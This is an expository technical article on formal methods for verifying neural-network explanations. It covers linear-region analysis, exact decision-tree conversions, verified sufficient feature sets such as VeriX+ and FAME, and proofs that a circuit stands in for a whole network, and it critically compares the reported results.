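For x from −1 to 2, f has three linear pieces: f(x) = x from −1 to 0, f(x) = −x from 0 to 1, and f(x) = −1 from 1 to 2. A linear function on a line segment or polygon has its highest and lowest values at the corners, so computing f at −1, 0, 1 and 2 is enough to prove that it stays between −1 and 0. For network A with inputs between −1 and 1, computing the output at −1, 0 and 1 gives the exact range [0, 1], which intervals could not give.

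The number of polygons can still grow exponentially in the worst case, although Sotoudeh and Thakur did not encounter this in practice. They used SyReNN to draw exact maps of where a network's decision changes, to repair networks, and to compute Integrated Gradients, a popular measure of feature importance. This measure averages the gradient along a line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the input in question. Knowing the linear pieces turns the average into a finite sum that can be computed exactly, but the result still depends on the baseline the user picks. A two-dimensional slice also covers only a tiny part of a space with 784 dimensions.

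Duan and colleagues' method allows regions with any number of dimensions but computes the linear pieces only as needed. It uses branch and bound, splitting a region only when the bounds don't determine a neuron's state. The bounds are always sound, and they become exact once a region has only one linear formula.

They also used the method to bound how much the output can change when someone sets a group of hidden values to zero. In a network that classifies the 34 members of a karate club, removing the five groups with the largest bounds reduced accuracy from 100% to 97.06%, and removing the five with the smallest had no effect. The drop is a single member, which is little evidence of how well the bounds identify important parts. The method's guarantees do not cover attention, an operation in language models that multiplies activations together, because the result is not piecewise linear.

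Instead of choosing a region in advance, a solver can look for one. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, define a logical explanation as a condition on the input that guarantees a certain label. To find one, they start from a sample and give the solver three statements:

1. The input equals the sample.
2. The network computes its output in the usual way.
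3. The label differs from the one that the network gives the sample.

The three statements contradict each other, and the solver proves it. From the proof, the method extracts a condition that is weaker than the first statement but still contradicts the other two. Every input that satisfies this condition must get the same label as the sample. The condition can relate features to each other, as in "x₁ + 2x₂ > 3", whereas many earlier methods give only a separate range for each feature.

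In an earlier version of this approach, the solver had to consider both states of every neuron, and it never finished within the time limit on networks with more than four hidden layers. Kolárik and colleagues use the sample's activation pattern to speed up the search. They can have the solver try that pattern first, which leaves the final guarantee unchanged, or fix some or all neurons in their states at the sample. Fixing neurons changes the network that the solver analyzes, so the method adds the conditions under which those neurons are in those states. They prove that the combined condition is a valid explanation of the original network. If every neuron is fixed, the added conditions are the sample's path condition.

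Fixing neurons can exclude inputs for which the conclusion is also true. For example, in network A, let the sample be x = 0.5 and the conclusion be "the output is above 0.2". With both neurons fixed, the output is x, so the widest possible explanation is x > 0.2. This excludes inputs below −0.2, for which the conclusion also holds. A compromise is to free only the neurons that change state between the sample and a similar input with a different label.

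Kolárik and colleagues tested these options on 100 samples from each of five datasets. The networks had 50 neurons per hidden layer, with up to 14 hidden layers for digits, traffic signs and small photographs and up to 8 for two medical datasets. A network with 14 hidden layers has 2^700 conceivable patterns. Fixing every neuron was fastest on the medical data and the traffic signs but ran into time limits on deeper networks for the digits and photographs. The compromise was usually the fastest or second-fastest option.

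On networks for predicting heart-attack risk, explanations confined to a single linear region were usually the widest, although one might expect them to be the narrowest. Of the explanations found with the compromise, 98% lay entirely inside the corresponding ones with every neuron fixed. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that this is because the regions are still large and their simpler shape makes it easier for the solver to generalise from the sample. They compared the explanations only on networks with one to four layers.

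The explanations can take up megabytes, so people need other tools to understand them. One such tool shows how much each pixel in an image of a digit can darken before the guarantee no longer holds.

### Is an exact tree the ground truth?

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents RENTT, a method that turns a network into a decision tree that gives the same outputs. The researchers describe explanations derived from the tree as "ground truth", which is the strongest claim made for this kind of analysis. Each level of the tree branches on whether one neuron is on, and each endpoint contains the linear formula for one activation pattern. For a network with hidden layers of two and three neurons, a full tree has up to 2^5 = 32 endpoints.

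Because full trees grow exponentially, RENTT includes only the patterns that occur in a given dataset. Monke and colleagues extrapolate that a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would take 3 to 30 minutes to convert and need 31 to 630 GB of memory. An earlier method that builds more of the tree would take about 10^57 seconds. The networks in their comparison of explanations were far smaller. Most had hidden layers of eight and four neurons, and the largest had 64 and 32.

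The reduced tree matches the network to within rounding error on the data used to build it. If a new input has a pattern that did not occur in those data, the tree has no path for it and gives no answer until someone uses the original network to add the missing path. The tree is therefore equivalent to the network only on inputs whose patterns it includes.

Even a complete tree may not be understandable. Each question in it concerns a weighted sum of all the inputs, for example 784 pixels, and there may be a great many questions. DeepCheck's digit network has 8,180 weights and constants, but a full tree for it could have a billion endpoints, each with a formula of 785 numbers for every digit. Monke and colleagues themselves call the trees too complex to understand. A reduced tree can still be informative. For example, some of their networks turned out to use a single linear formula for all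 the data, which suggests that the task did not need a neural network.

They summarise the tree as feature importance to make it readable. For each input, they report the coefficients in the relevant formula, both alone and multiplied by the feature values. These are essentially two of DeepCheck's measures. For a network trained to compute |x|, the coefficients are −1 for negative x and 1 for positive x, as expected. On realistic datasets, Monke and colleagues compared their results with those of three popular methods, including SHAP, which credits features for the difference between the output and an average output. The results differed by at least 150% on average, and by as much as 10,000% on some classification tasks. They conclude that the popular methods fail to capture the true importance of features.

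The tree gives the exact coefficients of the network's formula in each region, but this does not settle which summary of those coefficients is the right one. SHAP compares an input with an average, while RENTT describes the formula in the input's own region. Some of their disagreement comes from their different starting points. For |x|, SHAP starts from the average output of 0.5 and RENTT from 0, and the two broadly agree once the researchers correct for this. Monke and colleagues also acknowledge that "importance" has several meanings. Their summary for a whole dataset involves a further choice, since it gives every activation pattern equal weight, however many inputs have it.

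The summary also loses information about how the network computes its output. In the trees for networks A and B, the first condition is whether x is positive. The second is whether −x is positive for A and whether x + 1 is positive for B, so the complete trees differ. But for inputs between −1 and 1, both simplify to "if x is positive, the output is x; otherwise it is −x". This version is exact and easy to read, but it would be the same for any network that computes the absolute value over that range.

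## Can a proof show that the inputs an explanation names are enough?

Some explanations list input features, for example 100 of the 784 pixels in an image of a digit, as enough to determine the network's answer. This means that the answer stays the same as long as those features keep their values, even if the others change. The claim concerns only inputs and outputs, so existing verifiers can check it without a correspondence map.

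### Sufficient sets of features

Suppose a network f gives an input x some label, and each feature of x may change by at most ε. A set S of features is an abductive explanation of that label if

for all x′ in this region, if x′ equals x on every feature in S, then f gives x′ the same label as x.

The features outside S are free, meaning they can vary within the region in any combination. The statement is local robustness with some features held fixed. Early work let free features take any value. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this can make explanations too coarse to be useful. Recent tools for images usually keep ε small.

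The set of all features is always an abductive explanation, so researchers look for small ones. An explanation is minimal if removing any one feature from it would break the guarantee. It is minimum if no other explanation has fewer features. For example, take a classifier that answers "yes" when

2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2.

Let the input be (1, 1, 1) and let each feature vary between 0 and 1. Fixing either x₁ or both x₂ and x₃ keeps the sum at 2 or more, but fixing only x₂ or only x₃ does not. Both {x₁} and {x₂, x₃} are therefore minimal, and {x₁} is the minimum. Finding a minimum explanation can require searching through exponentially many minimal ones, so most tools look only for a minimal one.

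### One verifier call per feature

The standard method is the deletion algorithm. It starts with every feature in S and goes through them one at a time. For each feature, it uses the verifier to check whether the label is still guaranteed when that feature is freed along with those already freed. It removes the feature from S if the guarantee holds and keeps it otherwise. With a complete verifier, one pass is enough, because freeing more features only enlarges the region, so a counterexample found early remains a counterexample later.

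An MNIST image needs 784 calls, each of which can take exponential time in the worst case. The result also depends on the order in which the algorithm tests the inputs. In the example above, starting with x₁ frees it and leaves {x₂, x₃} as the explanation, while starting with x₂ and x₃ frees both and leaves {x₁}.

*VeriX* (2022) applied this method to image classifiers, starting with the pixels that affect the network's confidence least when altered. This order almost always gave a smaller explanation than the 100 random orders tried for each image. Wu and colleagues' successor, VeriX+, ranks each pixel by the bounds a verifier computes when only that pixel varies. It also tests pixels in batches. If the verifier proves that a whole batch can be free, one call replaces many. Otherwise, VeriX+ splits the batch in half.

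On a small convolutional network for GTSRB, a dataset of traffic-sign photographs, these changes reduced the average explanation from 569.0 to 355.8 pixels and the average time from 1,898 to 251 seconds. For one image of a 30 mph sign, VeriX named 276 pixels, many scattered over the background, while VeriX+ named 117 that centred on the number. Wu and colleagues say the second explanation makes more sense. But both tools verify sufficiency, and both explanations concern the same network and image, so the second looks more sensible because VeriX+ searched in a different order.

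### Freeing many features at once

Checking features separately and then freeing all those that pass would be faster but unsound. In the example, x₁ and x₂ can each vary alone, but if both fall to 0, the sum is only 1. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses abstract interpretation to account for such combinations.

Their method computes linear bounds of the kind described earlier. For each rival label i, these give an upper limit on the rival's score minus the correct label's score. Let bᵢ be the value of this limit at the original image, and let cᵢⱼ be the most that feature j can add to it by varying within its range. The contributions cᵢⱼ are never negative. The batch certificate for a set A of features is

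Φ(A) = the largest value, over all rivals i, of bᵢ + the sum of cᵢⱼ for j in A.

If Φ(A) is at most 0, no other label can score higher than the correct one, and all the features in A can be free at the same time.

Suppose there is one rival, the margin term bᵢ is −3, and three features have contributions of 1, 1.5 and 2. Freeing them separately gives −2, −1.5 and −1, so freeing any one alone is safe. Freeing the first two together gives −3 + 1 + 1.5 = −0.5, which is also safe. Freeing all three gives +1.5, so the certificate fails, though freeing all three may still be safe.

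If the margin term is positive, the certificate can't free any pixels. This can happen when the bounds cover a region in which every pixel varies. FAME therefore computes the bounds for a smaller region in which at most m pixels vary at once, and frees no more than m. It then recomputes the bounds with those pixels free and at most m others varying, and repeats this with different values of m until it finds no more pixels to free.

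Choosing the largest batch is a knapsack problem in which the features have weights and each rival sets a limit on the total. FAME greedily picks one feature at a time, taking the one with the smallest weight relative to the tightest limit. In a single round, this gave explanations within about nine features of the optimum in roughly a tenth of the time. After the batches, FAME tests the remaining features one by one with the same kind of bounds. An optional second phase uses adversarial attacks to find features that must stay fixed, then runs VeriX+ with the exact solver Marabou on the rest.

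Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+ on four networks that the VeriX+ researchers had trained. Each cell gives the average number of features in the explanation and the average time.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, bounds only | FAME followed by VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280.16 (13.87 s) | 225.14 (8.78 s) | 224.41 (13.72 s) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 159.78 (56.72 s) | 122.09 (5.60 s) | 113.53 (33.75 s) |
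| GTSRB, fully connected | 313.42 (56.18 s) | 332.74 (5.26 s) | 332.66 (9.26 s) |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338.28 (185.03 s) | 322.42 (7.42 s) | 322.42 (138.12 s) |

FAME was faster on all four networks, though only barely on the first when VeriX+ was run after it. Its explanations were smaller on three networks but larger on the fully connected GTSRB network, which contradicts the paper's claim that they are consistently smaller. The advantage on MNIST is uncertain because Wu and colleagues had reported averages of 179.5 and 100.8 pixels for VeriX+ on the two MNIST networks at the same ε, which are below FAME's. The two teams may have used different images or solver settings. All four networks are tiny, and the fully connected ones have only 20 hidden neurons.

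Boumazouza and colleagues also measure how far an explanation found with bounds is from a minimal one by counting the irrelevant features it still contains. They report averages of 44.21 and 104.09 for the MNIST networks and 11.93 and 219.57 for the GTSRB networks. These seem to be worst-case figures that count every feature the attacks had not shown to be necessary. The final run of VeriX+ removed far fewer features, with an average of 8.56 for the convolutional MNIST network and less than one for each of the others.

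The largest test used a ResNet for CIFAR-10 with five convolutional layers, where VeriX+ ran out of time or memory. One round of FAME freed an average of 5.53 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds freed an average of 476.38 in about 32 minutes, which leaves more than half the image in the explanation. The paper reports an average of only 240.84 freed pixels for the full procedure, although the extra steps should not reduce the number, possibly because the two averages cover different images.

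### Smaller networks and chosen rivals

Another way to save time is to shrink the network. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) merge neurons that behave similarly and replace each output with an interval wide enough to contain the original network's output. Any explanation that is sufficient for the merged network is then sufficient for the original, but an explanation can be sufficient for the original and not for the merged network. So when the merged network gives a counterexample to dropping a feature, the method tests that counterexample on the original. If the label changes there too, the feature stays in the explanation. Otherwise the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

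They illustrate this with a network of three inputs and three hidden neurons. If the second and third inputs are fixed, merging all three neurons gives output ranges of [12, 28] and [31, 59] for the two classes. The ranges don't overlap, so the proof succeeds. If only the third input is fixed, the ranges are [4, 28] and [17, 59]. These overlap, so the proof fails even though the original network keeps its label. Splitting one neuron off from the merged group narrows the ranges to [8, 22] and [37, 55], and the proof then succeeds.

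Given enough time, this method finds the same explanation as the deletion algorithm. It took 41% less time on MNIST, 36% less on CIFAR-10 and 56% less on GTSRB, though it still averaged 10,235 seconds per image on GTSRB, down from 23,504. When the researchers stopped both methods early, this method's explanations were smaller. After 100 seconds on MNIST, for example, they had 204.4 features, compared with 408.7 for the deletion algorithm.

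*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) takes a third approach, based on the argument that some errors matter more than others, so that mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign would be worse than mistaking it for "no passing". The user of its tool, ViTaX, picks one rival label, such as the 60 km/h sign. ViTaX ranks the features by how strongly they affect the rival's score, then uses binary search to find how many features, starting from the top of the ranking, can vary by ε at once without the rival overtaking the original label. This takes about log₂(n) verifier calls for n features, or about ten for an MNIST image.

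On MNIST, ViTaX named 121.47 features on average in 11.89 seconds, compared with 472.30 in 699.91 seconds for VeriX. On GTSRB, it named 30.57 in 47.23 seconds, compared with 764.97 in 1,536.34 seconds for VeriX. The times are only partly comparable, and the sizes are not comparable because VeriX names the features that must stay fixed, while ViTaX names features that may change. A short list from ViTaX means that the network tolerates changes to only a few of the most sensitive features, and the guarantee doesn't rule out a switch to a third label. For larger networks, with up to 693,802 parameters, Wang and colleagues used a different solver, CP-Star. The work they cite for it describes a probabilistic analysis, so those guarantees may hold only with high probability.

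### How the verifier affects the explanation

When a verifier returns "unknown", the deletion algorithm has to keep the feature, because freeing it might be unsafe. A weak verifier or a short time limit therefore tends to make explanations larger. Boumazouza and colleagues acknowledge that minimality is relative to the verifier.

Timeouts can add many pixels to an explanation. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports results for an MNIST network with about 230,000 ReLUs and a limit of 60 seconds per query. The average explanation had 452 pixels and took about four hours to compute. The verifier found no counterexamples, so every pixel was included because a query timed out. According to the paper, provably minimal explanations are feasible only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs.

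They propose a definition that makes this visible by sorting features into invariants, which the verifier proved can vary without changing the label, counterfactuals, for which it found a change of label, and unknowns. Unknown features can vary in later queries, which enlarges the region and makes counterexamples easier to find. On the same network, the average explanation had 456.66 pixels (207.33 counterfactuals and 249.33 unknowns) and took 74 minutes to compute. A counterfactual pixel may not be essential on its own, because the label may change only when unknown pixels vary too.

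The size of an explanation also depends on the order in which the search tests pixels. For a GTSRB network with 100 hidden neurons, the same algorithm and verifier produced explanations that averaged 851.64 pixels with VeriX's order and 289.56 with VeriX+'s.

### What the guarantee covers

Networks A and B have different hidden neurons but give the same outputs for x between −1 and 1, so they have the same abductive explanations in that range. For example, if x is 0, ε is 1, and the prediction is "the output is not negative", the prediction is true throughout the region for both networks, so the exact minimal explanation for both is the empty set.

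An actual tool might still give different explanations for A and B. Interval bounds are tight enough to prove that A's prediction holds when x varies, so the tool leaves x out of A's explanation. They are too loose to prove this for B, so x stays in B's explanation. A user could easily mistake this for a difference in what the networks rely on.

A proof that the named pixels are enough covers only changes of up to ε in the other pixels. If the network's label stays the same however the pixels change within ε, no pixel has to stay fixed and the explanation is empty, even though the network obviously uses the pixels to recognise the digit. This is common in networks trained to resist attacks. In Wu and colleagues' tests, it was true of 52.3% of the images that an adversarially trained MNIST network classified correctly, compared with 4% for an ordinary network. When the explanation does name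 pixels, the others can change by only 5% of the range from black to white at ε = 0.05, a value used for MNIST, so the rest of the digit remains plainly visible. The proof does not show that the named pixels would be enough if the others were blank.

### The case for sufficiency proofs

Defenders of these methods compare them with heuristic explanations. "If we can't trust the explainer, we can't trust the model," argues Bassan, in *Formal XAI*, a set of lecture slides. Anchors and SIS, two popular heuristics, also look for sets of features that are sufficient, but they test them on samples. Bassan and colleagues checked their output on 100 images from each dataset:

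| Method | Sufficient on MNIST | Sufficient on CIFAR-10 | Sufficient on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25% | 3% | 17% |
| SIS | 22% | 0% | 6% |
| Abstraction-refinement | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The comparison is a little unfair to Anchors, which is designed to find features that are sufficient with high probability, while the test allows no exceptions. Anchors is also much faster, taking 0.56 seconds per MNIST image compared with 121.95 seconds. But people who read a heuristic explanation may well take "these pixels determine the answer" literally, and on this evidence the literal claim is usually unproved or false. An abductive explanation makes a narrower claim that is true if the verifier is sound, even if the explanation includes more features than necessary.

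The size of an explanation can be useful even to someone who never looks at which pixels it contains. For an ordinary MNIST network, Wu and colleagues found that explanations averaged 177.20 pixels when the network was right and 398.85 when it was wrong. They also fed photographs from other datasets to a digit classifier. In pairs of one photograph and one real digit, explanation size identified the photograph 93% of the time for CIFAR-10 and 98% for GTSRB, better than the network's confidence did.

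## Can part of a network be proved to stand in for the whole?

An explanation that names a circuit, unlike one that names input features, makes a claim about the inside of the network. The usual test is to disable everything outside the circuit and check whether the network's behaviour stays the same. For example, network A computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and network B computes 2 ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1, so both output x for inputs from 0 to 1. Setting the right hidden neuron to 0 leaves A's output unchanged on these inputs but changes B's to 2x + 1. The explanation "the left neuron is enough for positive inputs" is therefore true of A and false of B.

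### Circuit discovery and patching

To look for a circuit, researchers first describe the network as a graph, of which the circuit is a part. The nodes are components such as neurons, the filters of an image network (pattern detectors applied across the image) or the attention heads of a language model (units that move information between words). An edge links two components when one takes the other's output as input.

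Patching means replacing the activations of some components with other values while the rest of the network computes as usual. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe the standard procedure as three runs. The first uses a normal input and stores every activation. The second uses a corrupted input that lacks the information the task depends on. In the third, the researcher swaps one component's activation between the normal and corrupted runs and records how the output changes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, a program that performs these experiments systematically and removes the connections with the least effect.

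A circuit is sufficient if it preserves the behaviour when everything else is patched. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, measure this as

sufficiency = (average performance with everything outside the circuit patched) / (average performance of the whole network).

Components outside a circuit may still handle edge cases, which an average can hide. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for such cases in three published language-model circuits. One was for sentences like "Afterwards, Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a necklace to", which the model GPT-2 should complete with "Anna". They ran a million pairs of normal and corrupted inputs and compared the circuit's predictions with the model's using KL divergence, which is 0 when two predictions are identical. The average for this circuit was 5.15 and the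 maximum was 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, perhaps because other components become active in romantic contexts. A circuit for completing year ranges did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer was the same as the model's.

The result also depends on the values used for patching. Zero is the simplest choice, but it is arbitrary and can push the network into states it doesn't normally reach. Using a component's mean over many inputs, or its value on another input, keeps the network closer to normal. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two used the same method, although small differences in method can change a circuit's score considerably. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components,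 instead of only the selected connections, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Even with a fixed method, a circuit can pass on a sampled input and fail on a nearby one. If we keep the left neuron in network B and fix the right one at 1, its mean for inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1, the circuit computes 2 ReLU(x), which differs from the network's output by x. With a tolerance of 0.1, the circuit passes at x = 0 and fails at x = 0.2.

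### Two guarantees over a region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the samples with a proof. Let f(z) be the network's output for input z, and let f_C(z | α) be the circuit's output when the components outside it have the values α. The circuit is input-robust over a region Z if

for all z in Z, ‖f_C(z | α) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ,

where α is fixed and δ is the tolerance. The region usually contains every image that differs from one of a few given images by at most ε in each pixel.

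The second guarantee fixes the input and varies the patch. A circuit is patching-robust if, for each given image x,

for all z in Z, ‖f_C(x | α(z)) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ,

where α(z) contains the values that the outside components take when the whole network runs on z. Hadad and colleagues call such circuits faithful, but in the terms used here they are consistent with the model.

Ordinary verifiers check one network at a time, so the researchers combine the network and the circuit into one. For input robustness, they make a copy of the circuit with its missing components fixed at α, and feed the same input to the network and the copy. The combined network outputs both sets of scores, and the verifier tries to prove that they never differ by more than δ. In the example with network B, the difference is ReLU(x + 1) − 1, which equals x when x ≥ −1. A verifier could prove a tolerance of 0.1 for inputs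 from −0.1 to 0.1, but any wider interval contains a counterexample.

For patching robustness, the full network runs on a varying input z, while the copy runs on a fixed input x. Extra connections carry the activations of components outside the circuit from the network to the copy. Suppose the circuit in B is again the left neuron and x is 0.5. The copy outputs 2(0.5) − (z + 1) + 1 = 1 − z, while the correct output is 0.5, so the error is the distance between z and 0.5. To prove both guarantees at once, the researchers use three parts: the network on the varying input, the circuit on the same input, and a second copy of the network that supplies the patches.

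### Four grades of minimality

A whole network is always consistent with itself, so a circuit is informative only if it leaves something out. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality with a toy network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1. It uses the operation "exclusive or", written ⊕, which gives 1 if two values differ and 0 if they are the same. Any value combined with itself therefore cancels. The network has six components:

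v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0.

The output is v₁ ⊕ v₂ ⊕ v₃ ⊕ v₄ ⊕ v₅ ⊕ v₆, which equals x₂ because everything except v₁ cancels. Removing a component means setting it to 0. A circuit counts as consistent only if it outputs x₂ for all four inputs.

| Grade | Condition on a consistent circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is impossible to remove | {v₁, v₆} |
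| Locally minimal | No single component is removable | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | No group of components is removable | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No consistent circuit has fewer components | {v₁} |

The paper's example of a quasi-minimal circuit is {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}, but it is also locally minimal, because removing v₁ makes the output 0 and removing any other component leaves its paired component uncancelled. Local minimality is weak because removing several components together can work even when removing each one alone does not. In {v₁, v₂, v₃}, removing v₂ or v₃ alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves v₁, which is correct.

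The circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} share no components, yet both compute the output exactly and neither can be reduced. {v₁} reads x₂ directly, while {v₂, v₄} computes x₁ and x₁ ⊕ x₂ and combines them so that x₁ cancels. Of the 64 possible sets of components, 16 are consistent, and five of those are subset-minimal.

Patching with values from another input doesn't distinguish the two circuits either. If the circuit is {v₂, v₄} and the other four components take their values from an input z, those values combine to z₂ ⊕ z₁ ⊕ (z₁ ⊕ z₂) ⊕ 0 = 0, so the output is still x₂. If the circuit is {v₁}, the patched values cancel in pairs. Each circuit therefore passes a test that varies both the input and the patch, so choosing between them requires another criterion.

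### When one pass of the search is enough

The basic search applies the deletion algorithm from the previous section to components instead of input features, usually working from the last layer to the first. One pass was enough for features because freeing more of them could only make the guarantee harder to meet. But removing more components from a circuit can make the guarantee easier to meet. In the toy network, {v₁, v₂, v₃} is consistent, {v₁, v₂} is not, and {v₁} is consistent again.

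Hadad and colleagues give an example in which the search fails completely. For x between 0 and 1, a network computes

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x,

with a separate hidden component for each term. Setting the first term to zero gives 0, setting the second to zero gives 2x, and setting the third to zero gives 0. None of these equals x for positive inputs, so the search keeps all three components, however many passes it makes. Yet removing the first two together leaves x, the correct output.

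Monotonicity rules this out, because it means that adding components to a consistent circuit never makes it inconsistent. Suppose the search kept a component c because the circuit became inconsistent without it. If the final circuit contained a smaller consistent circuit without c, then by monotonicity every circuit containing that smaller one would also be consistent, including the one the search rejected when it tried to remove c. This is a contradiction, so one pass gives a subset-minimal circuit.

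Monotonicity provably holds for circuits that stay within the tolerance for every input in a region Z, with patches from any input in a region Z′, if Z′ contains Z and the activations are closed under concatenation. Closure means that if two groups of components can each take certain values, some input in Z′ produces both sets of values at once. Adding a component to the circuit replaces its patched value with one that the network could produce anyway, and closure ensures that the proof already covers the resulting combination.

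Closure is a very strong condition. In network A, each hidden neuron can have the value 0.5, but no input gives both neurons that value. In the toy network, v₂ and v₃ are always equal. If v₂ is in the circuit and v₃ takes its value from another input, they may no longer cancel, which is why {v₁, v₂} fails even though {v₁} passes. In networks with several layers, the values in one layer determine those in the next, so closure also requires the later values to stay constant throughout the region.

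The researchers tested minimality on an MNIST network with two hidden layers, so it almost certainly violates the condition, and they do not report checking it. Their theorem therefore can't establish that the circuits are subset-minimal. This doesn't affect the proofs that a circuit's output stays close to the network's.

Monotonicity also gives a way to find the smallest circuit. A blocking set is a group of components of which every consistent circuit contains at least one. Suppose the subset-minimal blocking sets are {a}, {b, c} and {c, d}. The smallest circuit is then {a, c}, because it is the smallest set that includes a member of each. The circuit {a, b, d} is also subset-minimal, but it is larger. Computer scientists call the smallest such set a minimum hitting set, and although finding one is NP-complete, modern solvers often find one. If the search has found only some of the blocking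 sets, the size of their minimum hitting set is still a lower bound on the size of any consistent circuit.

### What the experiments found

Hadad and colleagues tested the method on small networks for three image-classification datasets (CIFAR-10, MNIST and GTSRB) and for TaxiNet, which uses runway images to estimate a control value for a taxiing aircraft. The components were neurons in the MNIST network and filters in the other three, where the fully connected layers always stayed intact. Each search produced a circuit for a batch of three test images, all from the same class in the classification tasks. GTSRB had 129 batches, and the other datasets had 100 each.

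The researchers compared two versions of the one-pass search, both with zero-patching. The sampling-based version checked only the three images. The other used the verifier α,β-CROWN to check the whole region around them, and removed a component only if the verifier could prove that the difference stayed within the tolerance. They then used the verifier to test the sampling-based circuits over the same region.

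| Dataset | ε | Components in network | Circuit size, sampled and proved | Sampled circuits that held up | Time, sampled and proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 72 | 16.5 and 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s and 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 34 | 12.6 and 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s and 612 s |
| GTSRB | 0.001 | 48 | 28.9 and 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s and 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 0.005 | 8 | 5.8 and 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s and 180 s |

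The proved circuits held up in 100% of cases, as they had to by construction. The more informative result is that a few extra components were usually enough to get a proof. On MNIST, an average of 4.1 neurons appeared only in the proved circuit and 0.8 only in the sampled one. (The paper gives the MNIST network 31 components in some places and 34 in others, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons add up to 34.)

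The comparison puts the sampling-based search at a disadvantage, because that search keeps removing components as long as the error on three images stays within the tolerance. Its circuits can end up so close to the tolerance that a small change in the input pushes them over it. The paper doesn't include a search that also tries altered copies of the images, which would probably do better. The paper's claim that "even infinitesimal perturbations" break sampled circuits is also too strong. The circuit and the network are both continuous functions, so a circuit whose error on an image is strictly below the tolerance stays within it for all inputs close enough to that image. Sampled circuits did better in smaller regions, where 46.0% held up on MNIST at ε = 0.005 and 73.7% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.007.

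The tolerance is loose for a claim that the circuit stands in for the network. In the classification tasks, the main test compares only the score of the correct class and allows a difference of 2 for CIFAR-10 and MNIST and 5 for GTSRB. With the standard conversion of scores to probabilities, raising one score by 5 multiplies the odds of that class by about 148. A circuit can therefore pass and still choose a different label from the network's. A different test on MNIST required the correct class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. This was easier to meet, and 73.0% of the sampled circuits met it throughout the region. Both kinds of circuit were also smaller than in the main test, with the proved ones averaging 12.0 neurons and the sampled ones 5.2.

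Some proved circuits are also larger than necessary because the verifier ran out of time. At ε = 0.05, the proved MNIST circuits contained 28.75 neurons on average, but only 25 of the network's 34 neurons can affect the score for the correct digit. The other nine are the output neurons for the other digits. The search took about 50 seconds per neuron, and each query was limited to 45 seconds of branch and bound, so most queries probably timed out, leaving in the circuit even neurons that have no effect on the score.

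To test patching robustness, the researchers compared circuits found with zero-patching, mean-patching and the verified method. The final test used patches from every image within ε of the original.

| Dataset | Held up, zero-patching | Held up, mean-patching | Circuit size, zero, mean and proved | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1, 64.1 and 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0, 19.2 and 17.0 | 715 s |
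| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6, 33.4 and 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8, 5.4 and 5.4 | 176 s |

Again, all the proved circuits held up. The percentages for the other two methods exclude cases where the final check timed out (31% on CIFAR-10). The proved CIFAR-10 circuits contain 91% of the network's filters, so they simplify it very little.

The last experiment required circuits to meet both guarantees at once on 50 MNIST images, tested one at a time. The researchers searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons, which took thousands of queries per image. Some circuits from the one-pass search were as small as the resulting lower bound, so they would be the smallest possible if monotonicity held.

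### How the choice of patch limits the proof

The patches in these experiments come from images that are almost identical to the original. In language-model research, a corrupted input usually lacks the information the task depends on. But an image of a 3 whose pixels have changed by at most 0.01 still shows a 3, and the patched components can still carry that information to the output. In network B, the left neuron alone is a patching-robust circuit for x = 0.5, with a tolerance of 0.1 and patches from inputs between 0.4 and 0.6. The right neuron lowers the output by 1.5 at x = 0.5, but the proof still succeeds because that neuron's value hardly changes between those inputs.

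As the region shrinks, the patched values approach the true ones and more components can be removed. The proved MNIST circuits had 23.2 neurons at ε = 0.05, 17.0 at 0.01 and 11.3 at 0.005. In one case in the minimality experiment, the search removed every component. An empty circuit reproduces the network's output for a nearby image, so it passes whenever that output varies by no more than the tolerance. Hadad and colleagues describe this case as vacuous and exclude it from their results.

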